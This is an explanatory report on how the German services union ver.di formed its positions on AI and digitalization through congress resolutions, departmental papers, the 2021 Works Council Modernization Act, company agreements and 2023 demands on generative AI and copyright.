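# ver.di's congress resolutions on artificial intelligence and digitalization

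## How ver.di's congress makes policy, and its digital policy before 2019

ver.di (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft, the United Services Union) is a German trade union for people who work in services, from nurses and bus drivers to journalists and programmers. Five unions merged to form it in March 2001, and it belongs to the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB). In 2019 it had 1.9 million members, which made it the country's second-largest union after the metalworkers' IG Metall, as Helga Müller noted in *Bundeskongress ver.di* (2019). Its highest decision-making body is the federal congress (Bundeskongress), a meeting of about 1,000 delegates that takes place every four years, elects the leadership and votes on policy.

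ver.di's positions on artificial intelligence, digitalization and data come partly from those votes and partly from papers by its departments, its executive and bodies close to it. A congress vote carries more weight inside the union than any such paper, so it matters which texts the delegates voted on.

ver.di's membership is unusually broad. In 2015 the union had thirteen divisions, according to *Ausgewählte Fragen zu den Gewerkschaften in Deutschland* (2016), a paper by the German parliament's research service. They covered finance, health, public administration, telecommunications and IT, logistics and retail, among other sectors, and one was for media, art and industry. The statutes, which Pfitzner (2023) reprints in part in *Ver.di-Dokumente zu Krieg, Frieden, (Ab-) Rüstung*, also allow freelancers and people in the liberal professions to join. One of the five founding unions, IG Medien,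 had organized media workers and artists. ver.di therefore represents both the insurance clerk who must rely mainly on labour law when her employer installs software that logs her work and the freelance illustrator who must rely mainly on copyright when a company copies his pictures for analysis.

### How a motion becomes a resolution

Policy starts as a motion (Antrag), usually from the conference of a district, region or division, from a group such as the youth organization, or from the union council (Gewerkschaftsrat), which leads ver.di between congresses. Delegates can also bring motions on current events to the congress itself, as they did in 2015 over a pay dispute in nurseries and social work.

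The 2015 congress had more than 1,200 motions to deal with, according to *Ver.di Bundeskongress 20.-26.9. 2015* (Balke-Esposito, 2015), a report for the Left Party's group in the Bundestag. Delegates cannot debate that many in a week, so a motions committee (Antragskommission) goes through them beforehand and recommends what the congress should do with each. On a big subject there is often a lead motion (Leitantrag), a broad text that sets the union's line, and the committee may advise delegates to treat narrower motions as settled by it. Delegates can propose amendments and argue against the committee's advice before they vote.

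A motion can have several outcomes, but it becomes a resolution (Beschluss) only if it is adopted. The 2015 examples below come from Balke-Esposito, and the 2019 example comes from *ver.di rückt ein kleines Stück nach links*, a LabourNet report on that congress by Jürgen Senge, a delegate.

| Outcome | What follows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The text becomes a resolution | 2015: a motion against the law on competing collective agreements in one firm |
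| Adoption with changes | The amended text becomes a resolution | 2015: a tax motion, which delegates changed to demand an end to income splitting for married couples |
| Acceptance as material | The leadership takes the text as input for its work | 2015: motions with specific demands on arms exports |
| Settlement by another motion | The other motion's wording counts | 2015: most motions for a 30-hour week |
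| Referral | The union council deals with the text later | 2019: almost 100 motions left over on the last day |
| Rejection | The demand fails | 2015: a tax-funded minimum pension |

When the congress treats one motion as settled by another, the original demand can be lost. In 2015, motions for a 30-hour week were treated as settled by the lead motion on working time, which endorsed "short full-time" work at full pay but gave no number of hours. An amendment to add figures failed. Anyone who read only the motions would overstate what the congress decided.

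Delegates usually follow the committee's recommendations. In 2015 the committee recommended treating a motion for a union-wide discussion of basic income as settled by another motion, which did not mention basic income. Supporters protested, but about 90 percent of delegates followed the recommendation. In 2019, however, delegates went against the committee's advice and voted for a state pension level of at least 53 percent, one of several reversals that LabourNet reported.

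A congress resolution commits ver.di but not employers or lawmakers. For example, in Resolution A 224 of 2011, on peace and security, which Pfitzner reprints, the congress demanded that Germany stop exporting weapons, called on members to join peace activities, and instructed ver.di's federal executive to support those activities. Only the instruction created a duty, and it applied to the union's own leadership. Binding an employer requires a collective agreement with ver.di or a workplace agreement with a works council, and binding everyone requires a law passed by parliament.

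The congress does not decide everything, even within ver.di. In response to several motions in 2015 to ban joint pay negotiations with rival unions, the chairman, Frank Bsirske, pointed out that this was a matter for the bargaining committees. The congress accepted the demand only as material for the executive.

### The two laws behind the demands

Codetermination (Mitbestimmung) is the legal right of employees' representatives to take part in certain employer decisions. In private firms, the representatives are the works council (Betriebsrat), which all employees elect, union members or not. The main provision for software is section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, which gives the works council a say in the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German labour courts read "designed" broadly, so the provision covers any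 device that can monitor employees, whatever the employer intends.

If an insurer wants a new claims program that records how many files each clerk closes in an hour, it has to reach agreement with the works council before switching the program on. The council can ask what the program records, who sees the figures and how long the firm keeps them. The two sides write the rules into a works agreement, which might allow only figures for whole teams or forbid using the figures in dismissals. If they cannot agree, either side can call in a conciliation board with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair, and the board's ruling replaces an agreement. If the insurer goes ahead alone, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

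This right is strong but narrow. The council cannot use it to veto the program just because the insurer will need fewer clerks. On job losses, the council has rights to information and consultation and, in larger restructurings, can negotiate compensation. This gap in its powers helps explain why ver.di kept asking for codetermination to be "modernized" even though section 87 already existed.

In public bodies, a staff council (Personalrat) has a similar role under separate federal and state laws. ver.di's *Digitalisierung* (2019), a flyer for public employees, pointed to the agreements through which staff councils limit technical monitoring, and demanded rights at least equal to those in private firms. It cited a 2018 DGB survey of public employees in which 44 percent said digitalization had increased surveillance and control of their work, 53 percent reported no change, and 2 percent reported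 a decrease.

Freelance creators get little from any of this, because the law provides works councils for employees. Their concern is the text-and-data-mining exception, section 44b of the German Copyright Act, in force since June 2021. It allows anyone to make automated copies of lawfully accessible works, without a licence or fee, to analyse them for patterns, trends and correlations. The copies must be deleted once they are no longer needed for the analysis. Rights holders can object in advance, but for works available online the objection counts only if it is machine-readable, so an illustrator who does nothing in effect permits the copying. The provision is newer than all the union policy described below, and became pressing for ver.di only with generative AI.

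### From the Berlin Manifesto to the 2015 mandate

ver.di's early digital programme was as much about the state as about the workplace. In 2008 the union published the Berlin Manifesto, a plea for strong public services in the information society. Annette Mühlberg (2018), in *Gemeinwohl, Demokratie und Gute Arbeit in der digitalen Gesellschaft*, listed its ten principles when she was head of ver.di's digitalization project group:

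1. Basic provision and open access.
2. Share knowledge and increase it.
3. No privatization of public goods in virtual space.
4. Strengthen self-government and the public sector's ability to steer.
5. Reliable democratic procedures and standards.
6. E-government with open standards.
7. Secure critical infrastructure.
8. Put data protection and the protection of personality into practice.
9. E-democracy for employees, and stronger codetermination.
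10. Do not leave public services to IT lobbyists.

Only the ninth is expressly about employees. The rest would also suit a civil-liberties group or an association of municipalities, which makes some sense for a union with so many members in town halls and public utilities.

The manifesto's formal status is unclear. An article in the journal of FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with the social effects of their field, describes ver.di as "adopting" it but does not name the body that did so. The manifesto cannot have been a congress resolution when it appeared in 2008, because the federal congress did not meet that year.

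A second line of policy started from working conditions. In 2007 ver.di launched an initiative for Good Work (Gute Arbeit), the German unions' standard for decent, healthy and secure work in which employees have a say. Its digital version was a set of guidelines for "good digital work". A speaker's note by Anja Kramer in *Digitalisierung gestalten*, slides from a ver.di training body, outlines their history. The guidelines began in the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society, went as a motion to the DGB's congress, and in 2015 became a work assignment for ver.di at its own congress. The note does not give the result of the DGB vote, but in ver.di's essay collection *Gute Arbeit und Digitalisierung* (2015), Bsirske and Monika Brandl refer to "DGB guidelines" that ver.di had initiated, which suggests that the DGB adopted them.

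Nadine Müller (2014), in *Die ver.di-Initiative Gute Arbeit*, set out the content for a research conference. The unions were to press for a right in the Working Time Act to log off and not respond, health and safety rules suited to digital work, and effective national and European data protection law, particularly for workers. Social insurance was to adapt to the risks of digital work, and codetermination was to be modernized at workplace and company level. The list also included better networks with guaranteed rights of access, and research into digital work that involved workers.

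Employers opposed this regulation. In the 2015 collection, Bsirske and Brandl quoted Ingo Kramer, president of the employers' confederation BDA, as saying that business will digitalize whatever it can. They replied that technology always leaves alternatives, so what to digitalize and how is a choice, and the people who do the work should have a say in it.

Criticism also came from within the union, from the opposite direction. In *Die Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt und die Debatte um eine neue Arbeitszeitpolitik*, Prahl objected shortly before the 2015 congress that ver.di was already signing joint declarations with the economics ministry and the chambers of commerce when it had hardly begun to work out its own position. He expected employers to turn higher productivity into job cuts, and wanted the union to prioritize a collective reduction in working hours. His objection about the order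 of events was fair, since the first joint declaration with the ministry dates from September 2014, a year before the delegates voted. The congress did little to meet his demand on working hours, passing the lead motion without a figure for them.

On digitalization itself the delegates gave the leadership a broad mandate. Nadine Müller (2017), in *Das Ringen um Gute Arbeit in Zeiten smarter Technik*, described the goal they set as the social, democratic and humane shaping of the digital upheaval. The fullest account of the motion is a short summary by Balke-Esposito, who lists these demands:

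- secure jobs and more training;
- a separate law on employee data protection;
- access for works councils to company email and intranets, since the noticeboard was out of date;
- codetermination on outsourcing, and a wider legal definition of "employee" to take in the many outside workers in a firm;
- social insurance for everyone who works, with clients paying a share for the self-employed people they hire;
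- diversity of media and opinion.

Several of these demands go further than the 2014 guidelines. The demand for codetermination on outsourcing, for instance, would have extended the works council's say well beyond the monitoring of staff. Neither the right to log off nor AI appears in the summary, but it is brief and may have left things out. The resolution's own wording is hard to find, so this report knows the 2015 demands only at second hand. Pfitzner, who collects ver.di's resolutions on peace policy, could no longer find the documents of the first four congresses online and used his own files.

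There is also little sign that delegates contested them. Balke-Esposito counted digitalization among ver.di's three priorities for the next four years, but it was not among the subjects on which she saw a lively debate begin. Delegates moved to close discussion so often that Bsirske went to the lectern to ask them to stop, with little effect.

In the following years ver.di's officials turned the mandate into proposals for legislation, one of which directly concerned section 87. A works council can hardly negotiate over a program it does not understand, and Nadine Müller called for a clear legal right for councils to bring in independent experts immediately, before an employer introduces new software. The labour ministry proposed a similar right in its white paper on the future of work. According to Kramer, ver.di welcomed the idea but rejected limiting it to companies with 300 or more employees.

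By September 2018 the programme mentioned AI by name. In her update of the ten principles, Mühlberg demanded that employers such as call centres not use AI to measure their workers' emotions and assign work accordingly. She also said that for codetermination to work, employees' representatives must be able to understand how software works and what it may lead to, and to have it changed. Without this, their right to negotiate is of little use. These were proposals by a ver.di department, like the separate position paper on AI that the union drew up around the same time, and no congress had yet voted on them.

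## The 2019 congress in Leipzig and its follow-up to 2022

ver.di's officials had a position on AI before the delegates had voted on one. The paper they drew up bears two dates, November 2018 and May 2019, and its title translates as "AI: What for, what and how should algorithms learn?" The federal congress met in Leipzig four months after the later date. Far more is on record about the paper than about the votes, so a comparison of the two has gaps on the congress side.

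### The AI paper and the May conference

Nadine Müller, head of ver.di's department for innovation and Good Work, summarized the paper in *Künstliche Intelligenz (KI) als Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* (2023), her slides for a talk in Berlin. (Helga Müller, who reported on the 2019 congress, is a different person.) Her list begins with demands concerning society at large. The public should work out through dialogue what Germany wants AI for, and democratic procedures should steer its development. "Red lines" should rule out some uses, for example through a ban on autonomous weapons.

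For systems on the permitted side of those lines, ver.di wanted:

- a clearly responsible body and a strictly limited purpose;
- an impact assessment in line with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations to judge the dangers to people before they begin risky processing of personal data;
- defined ways to intervene, and product liability, so that manufacturers answer for the damage their systems cause;
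- thorough testing, and more research into AI safety and the effects on work;
- labels on chatbots and artificial voices.

ver.di's demands on work followed from its older Good Work programme. Under the heading "Good Work by Design", the union wanted works councils, staff councils and employees to take part as early as possible, while a system could still be changed cheaply. It wanted them to have expert advice on AI and a stronger say in the protection of personality rights, the German legal term for a person's rights over their private life, image and data. Employers would have to assess health risks before introducing AI. ver.di also called on the state to support employees who cut their hours to study, and to pass federal rules on further training.

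The paper called for social insurance to receive a share of the gains from AI. German social insurance depends heavily on wage contributions, so an insurance company that replaces clerks with software pays in less, even if its profits rise. The paper also named shorter working hours as one answer to job losses. Müller's summary gives neither a rate for the levy nor a number of hours, so it is hard to judge how far either demand would go.

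On 21 and 22 May 2019, ver.di held a conference on AI at its Berlin headquarters in partnership with the unions' Hans Böckler Foundation. The event was separate from the federal congress, despite its German name, Digitalisierungskongress. ver.di's *Programm Digitalisierungskongress 2019* (2019) lists talks and twelve workshops but no motions or votes, and offers free registration to anyone. The labour minister, Hubertus Heil, was scheduled to join the closing panel with Iris Plöger of the industry federation BDI and Frank Werneke, then ver.di's deputy chairman. The AI organization ALLAI (2019) reported that its president, Catelijne Muller, gave a keynote on keeping humans in command.

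One workshop dealt with calculating employees' moods from biometric data, a practice that ver.di's digitalization group had wanted to forbid a few months before. Tawny, a Munich company, was developing an algorithm that supposedly does this, for example to find out who is in the right state for a sales call. ver.di invited Tawny's managing director to discuss it with a Telekom works council member and a professor of labour law. The organizers evidently saw uses for algorithms as well as dangers, since another workshop let participants try out a prototype for planning hospital shifts jointly, with some playing the planners and others the staff on the roster.

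Another workshop covered journalism, specifically articles that computers write from sports, weather or stock market data. None of the twelve workshops was about copyright, and Müller's summary of the AI paper doesn't mention it either. In 2019 ver.di's AI policy largely addressed employees and citizens, and it offered little to illustrators whose pictures a company might copy for analysis.

### What the delegates adopted

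The congress opened on 22 September 2019 with a speech by Germany's federal president, according to *Ver.di* (2019), a report by USF, a union of European civil servants. Pfitzner says it ended on 29 September, while LabourNet and Helga Müller say 28 September. The earlier date is more likely, because Müller also writes that the congress lasted seven days, which would put its last day on the 28th.

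The only 2019 resolution on AI whose wording is on record is E 135, "For Peace and Disarmament", which Pfitzner copied from ver.di's online database of motions. It commits the union to oppose research that develops autonomous weapons with AI. It also opposes the use of such weapons by the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, even if others have developed them. Pfitzner lists the text as a resolution but does not say who moved it or give the vote count.

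The 2015 peace resolution did not mention AI, though it dealt with research that serves both military and civilian ends, and the same congress adopted a motion against drone missions. In 2019 the new sentence on AI stood beside demands that universities and public research institutes have enough public money to turn down military contracts, and that their rules restrict research and teaching to peaceful purposes. ver.di also organizes soldiers and civilian employees of the Bundeswehr, and E 135 rules out a kind of weapon while accepting the army's role in national defence.

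The resolution on digitalization at work is much harder to identify. Helga Müller reported, in a single sentence, that the congress had demanded regulated use of new technology and wider codetermination when companies introduce it. She gave no number, title or mover. The demand may have been part of the union council's lead motion, which LabourNet places under "good work and good services", but neither writer says so. The resolution's text remains untraced, and Pfitzner's collection does not include it because he gathered only resolutions on peace.

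The table sets the position paper against the decisions that reports of the congress contain.

| Subject | Position paper, 2018–2019 | Reported decisions of the congress, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A ban, as an example of a red line | No research to develop them and no use by the Bundeswehr (E 135) |
| Regulation | Limited purposes, impact assessment, testing, product liability, labels on chatbots | Regulated use of new technology, no details reported |
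| Codetermination | Earliest possible participation, expert advice, a stronger say on personality rights | Wider codetermination when companies introduce technology |
| Employee data | Protection of personality rights and human dignity | None reported |
| Skills training | State support for part-time study, federal rules on further training | None reported |
| Working time | Shorter hours as one answer to job losses | "Short full-time" as a goal, and a debate within ver.di on 30 hours |
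| Social insurance | Money from the gains of AI | None reported |

"None reported" does not mean "rejected". Helga Müller wrote that her paper had gone to press before all the resolutions were known, and the congress dealt with more than a thousand motions. The overlap on weapons is close, but it does not prove that the delegates took the idea from the AI paper. They could as easily have taken it from the peace movement, with which ver.di was already campaigning for disarmament.

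The flyer *Digitalisierung*, which the codetermination section at ver.di's headquarters issued for public employees, is the text on data and training closest in date to the congress. Its print code suggests September 2019, the month of the congress. The section wanted employers to spend more money and allow more time for training, and called for legal, technical and organizational safeguards for employees' data. It also demanded a right to be unreachable outside agreed working and on-call hours, which unions had been seeking since at least 2014. These demands came from a department and do not show what, if anything, the delegates decided on the same subjects.

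As in 2015, digitalization was probably not among the main disputes in Leipzig. EPSU (2019), the European federation of public service unions, counted collective bargaining, membership and the new leadership among the main issues, and highlighted the demand for a minimum wage of 12 euros. Jürgen Senge's long report for LabourNet covers agency work, pensions, lignite mining and the far-right party AfD, among other topics, but does not mention digitalization.

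### The dispute over 30 hours

About 30 motions called for a shorter working week, many of them for 30 hours at full pay, with extra staff to make up the missing hours. One came from the media division in Berlin and Brandenburg, which wanted a broad campaign. In June 2019 ver.di's district health board in northern Hesse had welcomed that campaign as a possible first step.

Delegates proposed two amendments to the lead motion, one demanding the 30-hour week and the other only a broad discussion of it within ver.di. According to LabourNet, the motions committee recommended rejecting both, but a large majority voted for the discussion. Supporters carried banners through the hall and onto the stage, humming the Marseillaise.

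The two reports of this vote differ sharply. Senge called it a success that working time was back at the centre of union policy. Helga Müller complained that the congress had rejected the motions for shorter hours and kept the lead motion's goal of short full-time work, which she called "very vague", quoting the left-wing daily *junge Welt*. Both can be right, because the delegates did not adopt 30 hours as a demand but did oblige the union to discuss it. That went a little further than the 2015 congress.

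Müller expected companies to use digital technology to cut jobs and speed up the remaining work, and she saw shorter hours as a way to counter this. In her view, a say in how a company introduces software does little for the people it will no longer need. This criticism is fair to section 87, which gives works councils no veto over job losses, but less fair to the 2018–2019 AI paper, whose demands included shorter hours, though with no specific figure.

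Both critics write from the left. Müller's article appeared in *Neue Internationale*, the paper of the Trotskyist group Arbeiter*innenmacht. She wanted a class-struggle movement of ordinary members against the union's leadership and proposed expropriating newspaper publishers. Senge is much closer to the institution. He had been a delegate to all but one of ver.di's congresses since 2001 and had long sat on its regional board in North Rhine-Westphalia. He wrote for a left-wing labour website, under a headline that welcomed a small move to the left.

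Senge's main criticism of the motions committee was that it was often badly prepared and had to change its recommendations after debates on the floor. He also thought it had misjudged the mood over agency work, where an amendment for long-term abolition passed by 439 votes to 390. That narrow margin suggests a divided congress more than an out-of-touch committee. The large majority for a debate on 30 hours is better evidence for his complaint.

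### A survey and a checklist

ver.di's Innovation Barometer, a survey, dealt with AI in the service sector in 2019. Nadine Müller was still using it four years later, under headings on the spread of AI, its consequences, and the wish for stronger codetermination rights and for more information and advice. Headings do not reveal whom ver.di asked, how many replied or how large the majorities were. They indicate the direction of the answers and nothing about their strength.

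The percentages in the same slides come from another survey, the DGB's Good Work index of 2022. In ver.di's analysis of that index, 85 percent of service-sector respondents worked with digital tools and 21 percent with AI. AI use was highest in information and communication (41 percent), followed by finance and insurance (37 percent) and utilities (30 percent). These figures do not measure opinions on codetermination in 2019.

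The union also wrote ethical guidelines for AI, which Müller's slides do not date. She described them as a way to convey a union view, as a checklist, and as a step toward a catalogue of requirements for planning, developing and buying AI systems. Many of the thirteen headings, such as transparency, sustainability, accessibility and freedom from discrimination, could appear in any company's code of ethics. Others are more specific to a union, such as job security and training, health, and employees' room to act and decide for themselves. A works council could use the last of these to ask a supplier whether a clerk may overrule the program and how doing so would affect her performance figures.

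Such guidelines cannot compel an employer to answer, so Müller's department also worked on the texts of agreements. Between 2017 and 2020, a ver.di working group held workshops on what collective and workplace agreements on digital work should contain. In June 2021, it published recommendations on training and on managing change when employers introduce AI. The suggested topics include definitions, scope, working time, health and job security.

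### The Works Council Modernization Act

The clearest legal change in these years was the Works Council Modernization Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz) of June 2021, which partly met ver.di's older demand for easier access to experts for works councils. Normally a council has to show that it needs an expert, and an employer who disagrees can delay the decision. Under the amended section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act, an expert counts as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee.

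The right also applies in companies with fewer than 300 employees, which is more than the labour ministry had once offered. However, the easier route covers only AI, which is narrower than the ministry's earlier offer. The insurer's works council can use it if the new claims program learns from past cases, but not if the program follows fixed rules, even if it records the same things about each clerk. The act does not define AI, and Nadine Müller pointed out in her slides that there is no agreed definition. Employers and works councils can therefore argue about whether a program counts as AI before they discuss what it does.

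Müller judged that the act had "merely" made it easier to call in experts. She left out two smaller clarifications. Employers must include planned uses of AI when they inform the council about changes to working procedures, and the council's rights over guidelines for selecting staff also apply when AI draws up the guidelines. But neither gives the council a new say over AI systems as such, so her main complaint is still valid.

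Müller saw the lack of a binding "procedural" right of codetermination as the main gap. A conventional works agreement suits software that stays much the same after signing. An AI system may change as it processes new data or when the company connects it to other systems, so the agreement may no longer fit a year later. A procedural right would give the works council a say throughout, from planning to later changes. Müller also pointed to similar ideas in a 2020 paper from a government-backed expert platform on AI, in which ver.di took part. The paper suggested an AI council with equal numbers from both sides and "living" agreements that the parties adjust regularly.

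The act also left staff councils where they were, since it amended only the law for private companies.

### Agreements in companies

Only part of ver.di's programme had become law, so the union also worked with individual employers. Christoph Schmitz, elected at the congress with 96.64 percent, the best result on the new executive, was responsible for media, finance, utilities, and telecommunications and IT. According to the 2022 index, AI was most common in the last three. In December 2020 he and IBM's labour director introduced a joint study, Fregin, Levels and colleagues (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, with case studies of a personnel chatbot at Siemens and of digital assistants in Telekom's customer service.

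ver.di and IBM normally negotiated over pay, training and early retirement. On AI they decided to pay for research first, because they thought that many of the questions still needed formulating and that quick collective agreements alone would not make sense. They focused on the effects of AI inside companies and expressly left aside how many jobs it might replace across the labour market. For Helga Müller, that omission would have confirmed her complaint about social partnership. There was a practical reason for it, since Fregin and colleagues considered reliable long-term forecasts of employment hardly possible, though they also wrote that mass unemployment was probably not a justified fear for the next ten years.

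The Telekom manifesto of 2022 is a company-level arrangement that adds to the law and goes beyond the usual codetermination on IT. Nadine Müller described it as a standard framework for AI, with especially close supervision of critical systems. It lists twelve factors. Some would be familiar to any works council, such as compliance with the law, protection of personality rights and ergonomics. Others concern whether a system is useful in the work process, whether people can control it, whether its risks are proportionate, and whether it is robust, socially acceptable and compatible with Good Work. A group of experts with equal numbers from both sides develops a model for grading risks and recommends ways to limit them.

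If Telekom wanted software that analyzes customers' calls and suggests answers to the agent, the works council could negotiate under section 87 over whether the software records the agent's speed or tone of voice. Under the manifesto's factors, the two sides would also consider whether the suggestions are good, whether the agent can ignore them, and who notices when they are wrong. A tool that only looks up tariffs would presumably need little supervision, and one that assigns calls to agents would need much more.

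The grading resembles a scheme that the German government's Data Ethics Commission proposed in 2019 and that Müller also presented. The scheme distinguishes decisions that people make with the help of an algorithm's results, decisions in which those results leave people little real choice, and decisions that the system makes by itself. The rules should become stricter as the system decides more.

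It is less clear how firmly the manifesto binds Telekom. Its name suggests a statement of principles, and Müller did not describe any means of enforcing it. For IBM, by contrast, she listed a group works agreement, which has direct legal force for the employees it covers.

At the insurer Ergo, ver.di signed a collective agreement on a "social framework" for the changes, and the works council agreed a procedure for AI with the company. Ergo's first AI application, in 2019, selected sickness benefit claims for a second check. The company also uses two bots in its long-term care insurance, the second since April 2014, according to Müller. An insurance clerk told ver.di that the bots had taken over some of her work and made the rest more interesting. She also said that her department had not shrunk and that management had promised to cut no jobs. This is one employee's account in a union publication,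 and Müller's slides do not show whether the collective agreement contains that promise.

When Müller explained ver.di's AI policy in November 2023, she presented the paper of 2018 and 2019 as the union's first positions, followed by the ethical guidelines. She did not cite the Leipzig resolution on digitalization.

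## The 2023 congress in Berlin and generative AI

ver.di's sixth federal congress met in Berlin from 17 to 22 September 2023. Ten months earlier the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that writes text on request, and generative AI had reached the general public. Two of the union's creative sections published demands on the new technology in the month of the congress. What the delegates decided about it is even harder to establish than what the Leipzig congress decided in 2019.

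### The missing resolutions

The only Berlin resolution on record is E 084, "Perspectives for Peace, Security and Disarmament in a World in Upheaval", which Pfitzner lists in the October 2023 edition of his collection. The title does not show who moved it or whether the delegates renewed the Leipzig congress's opposition to autonomous weapons. No Berlin resolutions on AI, digitalization, data or copyright have been traced, so it is unknown whether generative AI appeared in the congress's texts.

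The full text of any resolution on generative AI from the 2023 congress is missing, but the delegates may well have passed one. The congresses of 2015 and 2019 both made decisions on digitalization, and the full text of those is missing too.

Two publications from within ver.di suggest, at most, that the congress had not settled the union's line on generative AI. Both would have been natural places to report an important vote on AI. *#krassmedial KI im Journalismus* (2023), an issue of the union's media magazine Menschen Machen Medien, came out around the start of October and dealt mainly with AI. Its contents page lists no article on the congress, only a podcast about being a delegate. But the issue mostly documented a summer event, and the editors may have planned it long before the vote. The other publication is a talk that Nadine Müller gave seven weeks after the congress. She presented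 the papers of the two creative sections as "work in progress" and cited no Berlin resolution. She did not cite the Leipzig resolution on digitalization either, so her omission of the Berlin resolution is weak evidence.

### The leaflet from arts and culture

ver.di's arts and culture section published its demands before the congress, in the leaflet *Gute Arbeit in der Kultur stärken* (2023). The file is dated 1 September, sixteen days before the congress opened. The congress did not help write the leaflet, and there is no sign that delegates later adopted it or referred to it. For the union's other texts on AI, the section sent readers to a web page under the heading "resolutions and positions", which makes it easy to confuse the two.

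The section accused AI companies of training their models on creators' works, usually without permission or payment, and said some of the works had been obtained unlawfully. It called this *Raubbau*, the German word for exploiting a resource until nothing is left. Its reasoning was that models need new human works to keep up the quality of their output, so companies that destroy artists' incomes deplete their own supply of training material.

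The section also worried that digital artists would be left putting the finishing touches on generated images, translators correcting machine drafts, and authors repairing wooden dialogue in computer games. It expected this work to be monotonous and tiring, and to pay less than creating the original. These concerns extend the older Good Work programme to people who mostly have no works council. In April 2023, associations of writers and translators from Germany and Austria had already called for a minimum hourly rate for correcting machine translations.

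Florian Butollo, a researcher at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, was calmer about jobs. In a keynote, which Menschen Machen Medien printed in abridged form, he recalled a 2013 US study that put up to 47 percent of jobs at risk from automation, and noted that employment in Germany had grown since then. This is a good point about total employment, but it does not address falling pay, such as that of a translator who keeps her clients but earns lower fees.

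The section's remedies included:

- consent, so that companies may use works for text and data mining, and thus for training models, only if their creators have actively released them;
- an appropriate share for creators of the money companies earn from models built on their works;
- disclosure of training data wherever it contains copyrighted works or personal data;
- labels on AI products, and a certification system for AI in which creators take part;
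- free choice of tools, so that clients cannot dictate which technical aids a creator uses;
- public funding to counter falling prices in the creative industries;
- workplace and collective agreements on AI, with employers telling staff and freelancers where they use it and why.

One reason for the labels is that copyright law protects only works that a person has created. An illustrator who uses AI as an aid keeps her copyright if she determines the picture's form. Without labels, a client could pass off a purely generated picture as protected, and collecting societies, which collect and distribute fees for creators, might pay out for it.

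Under the heading of data sovereignty, the section extended the principle of consent to everyone. AI companies would need active consent to use the data people leave behind when shopping online or using social media, and would have to pay for each use. This fits awkwardly with ver.di's older data policy. The Berlin Manifesto and the AI paper of 2018 and 2019 treated personal data as something to protect, whereas a payment for each use puts a price on it and gives people short of money the most reason to sell.

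The section also declared that algorithms cannot replace the emotion and creativity in cultural work. This is hard to reconcile with its fear for creators' incomes, because clients would be unlikely to drop illustrators if machines could not produce a passable substitute. The demand for payment does not depend on the claim, since an illustrator whose pictures helped a company build a rival product has more reason to complain if the product is good.

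### An author's texts under two rules

Suppose a freelance author publishes short stories on her website. An AI company copies them, along with millions of other texts, using a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. The company then trains a language model on the copies, using software that adjusts the model's internal values until the model predicts the next word well.

At ver.di's 2023 summer academy on AI in journalism, the copyright lawyer Jasper Prigge applied the text-and-data-mining exception to cases where a company trains an AI model on an author's stories. On his reading, the company may copy the stories unless the author has objected in machine-readable form. It must eventually delete the copies, but it keeps the model. Section 32 of the Copyright Act does not help the author either, because it entitles authors to appropriate pay for the rights they grant, and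 she has granted the company none.

An author can object to text and data mining by adding a notice to her website's robots.txt file, which Prigge compared to house rules for crawlers. Menschen Machen Medien reported that he pointed out two weaknesses. First, crawlers can ignore the file. Second, he said, a website could not at that time admit Google's crawler for the search engine while refusing it for text and data mining, so an author who wanted readers to find her stories had to leave them open to copying.

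Under the rule ver.di wanted, a company would have to ask a writer before copying her work, and her silence would count as refusal. If she agreed, she would receive a share of the proceeds. The section suggested handling the payments like the levy on copying devices, which manufacturers pay to collecting societies that pass the money on to creators. For writers, the society would be VG Wort.

The levy and the right to refuse are hard to reconcile. The device levy compensates authors for private copying, which the law allows without their consent. An author who can refuse has less need of a flat levy, since she could negotiate a price or have a collecting society do it for her. The section did not explain how it would combine the two, name a rate, or propose a rule for models that companies had already trained. Much would also depend on the demand for disclosure, because an author cannot enforce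 her refusal or claim a fee unless she can find out whether a company has copied her stories.

It is easier in German than in English to distinguish this from the training of employees, which unions usually call *Weiterbildung* or *Qualifizierung*. The section wanted companies that hand work over to AI to inform and involve the affected employees from the start and to offer them voluntary courses. These courses might not reach the author, who is not an employee. Peter Freitag, deputy chairman of the dju, the journalists' union within ver.di, said at the summer academy that freelancers have to be able to afford further training.

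### The paper on journalism

Nadine Müller linked to the second paper on the dju's website, but it is a "discussion paper" by ver.di's section for media, journalism and film. Menschen Machen Medien's summary several times attributed the paper's points to "ver.di" as a whole, which gives them more authority than the label "discussion paper" does. The summary mentions no congress vote on the paper and no referral to the congress, and there is no record of the congress being involved in the paper.

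The section started from the principle that humans must always keep editorial responsibility, because journalists have a duty of care that they cannot pass on to a program. It called replacing journalism with machines unacceptable. The magazine's editors printed similar rules for themselves in the same issue. Their authors may use AI for research but are responsible for the accuracy of the result, and the magazine publishes nothing produced by AI alone.

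The section also wanted readers to be able to see at once what people had made and how far AI had been involved. It called on the German states to make labels compulsory in their joint media treaty, and on the industry to commit to common standards in the meantime. The magazine gave the example of a special issue from the publisher Burda with 99 pasta recipes, produced with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Burda did not disclose this in the issue and confirmed it only when the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* asked.

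A label showing the degree of AI use is harder to design than one for such cases. Most newsrooms had long been using AI to translate, transcribe and search, and readers would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on every article involving these tools. The magazine adopted a more practical rule for itself and labelled texts, graphics and photos that AI had partly produced.

On data quality, the section proposed certifying AI tools for data protection, freedom from discrimination, balance, and the share of professional content in their training data. Newsrooms could use only certified tools. This rule would at first have excluded nearly all tools, because the section was still calling for the standards that certification required. The news agency dpa was more permissive. Its April 2023 guidelines encouraged staff to experiment, although the agency did not yet use generative AI in production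 and had banned AI images for copyright reasons.

The section asked for payment when companies train models on the work of journalists, photographers and sound engineers. It argued that unpaid use went against the spirit of the EU's copyright directive. The magazine's summary does not mention a requirement for prior consent, the arts section's more far-reaching demand.

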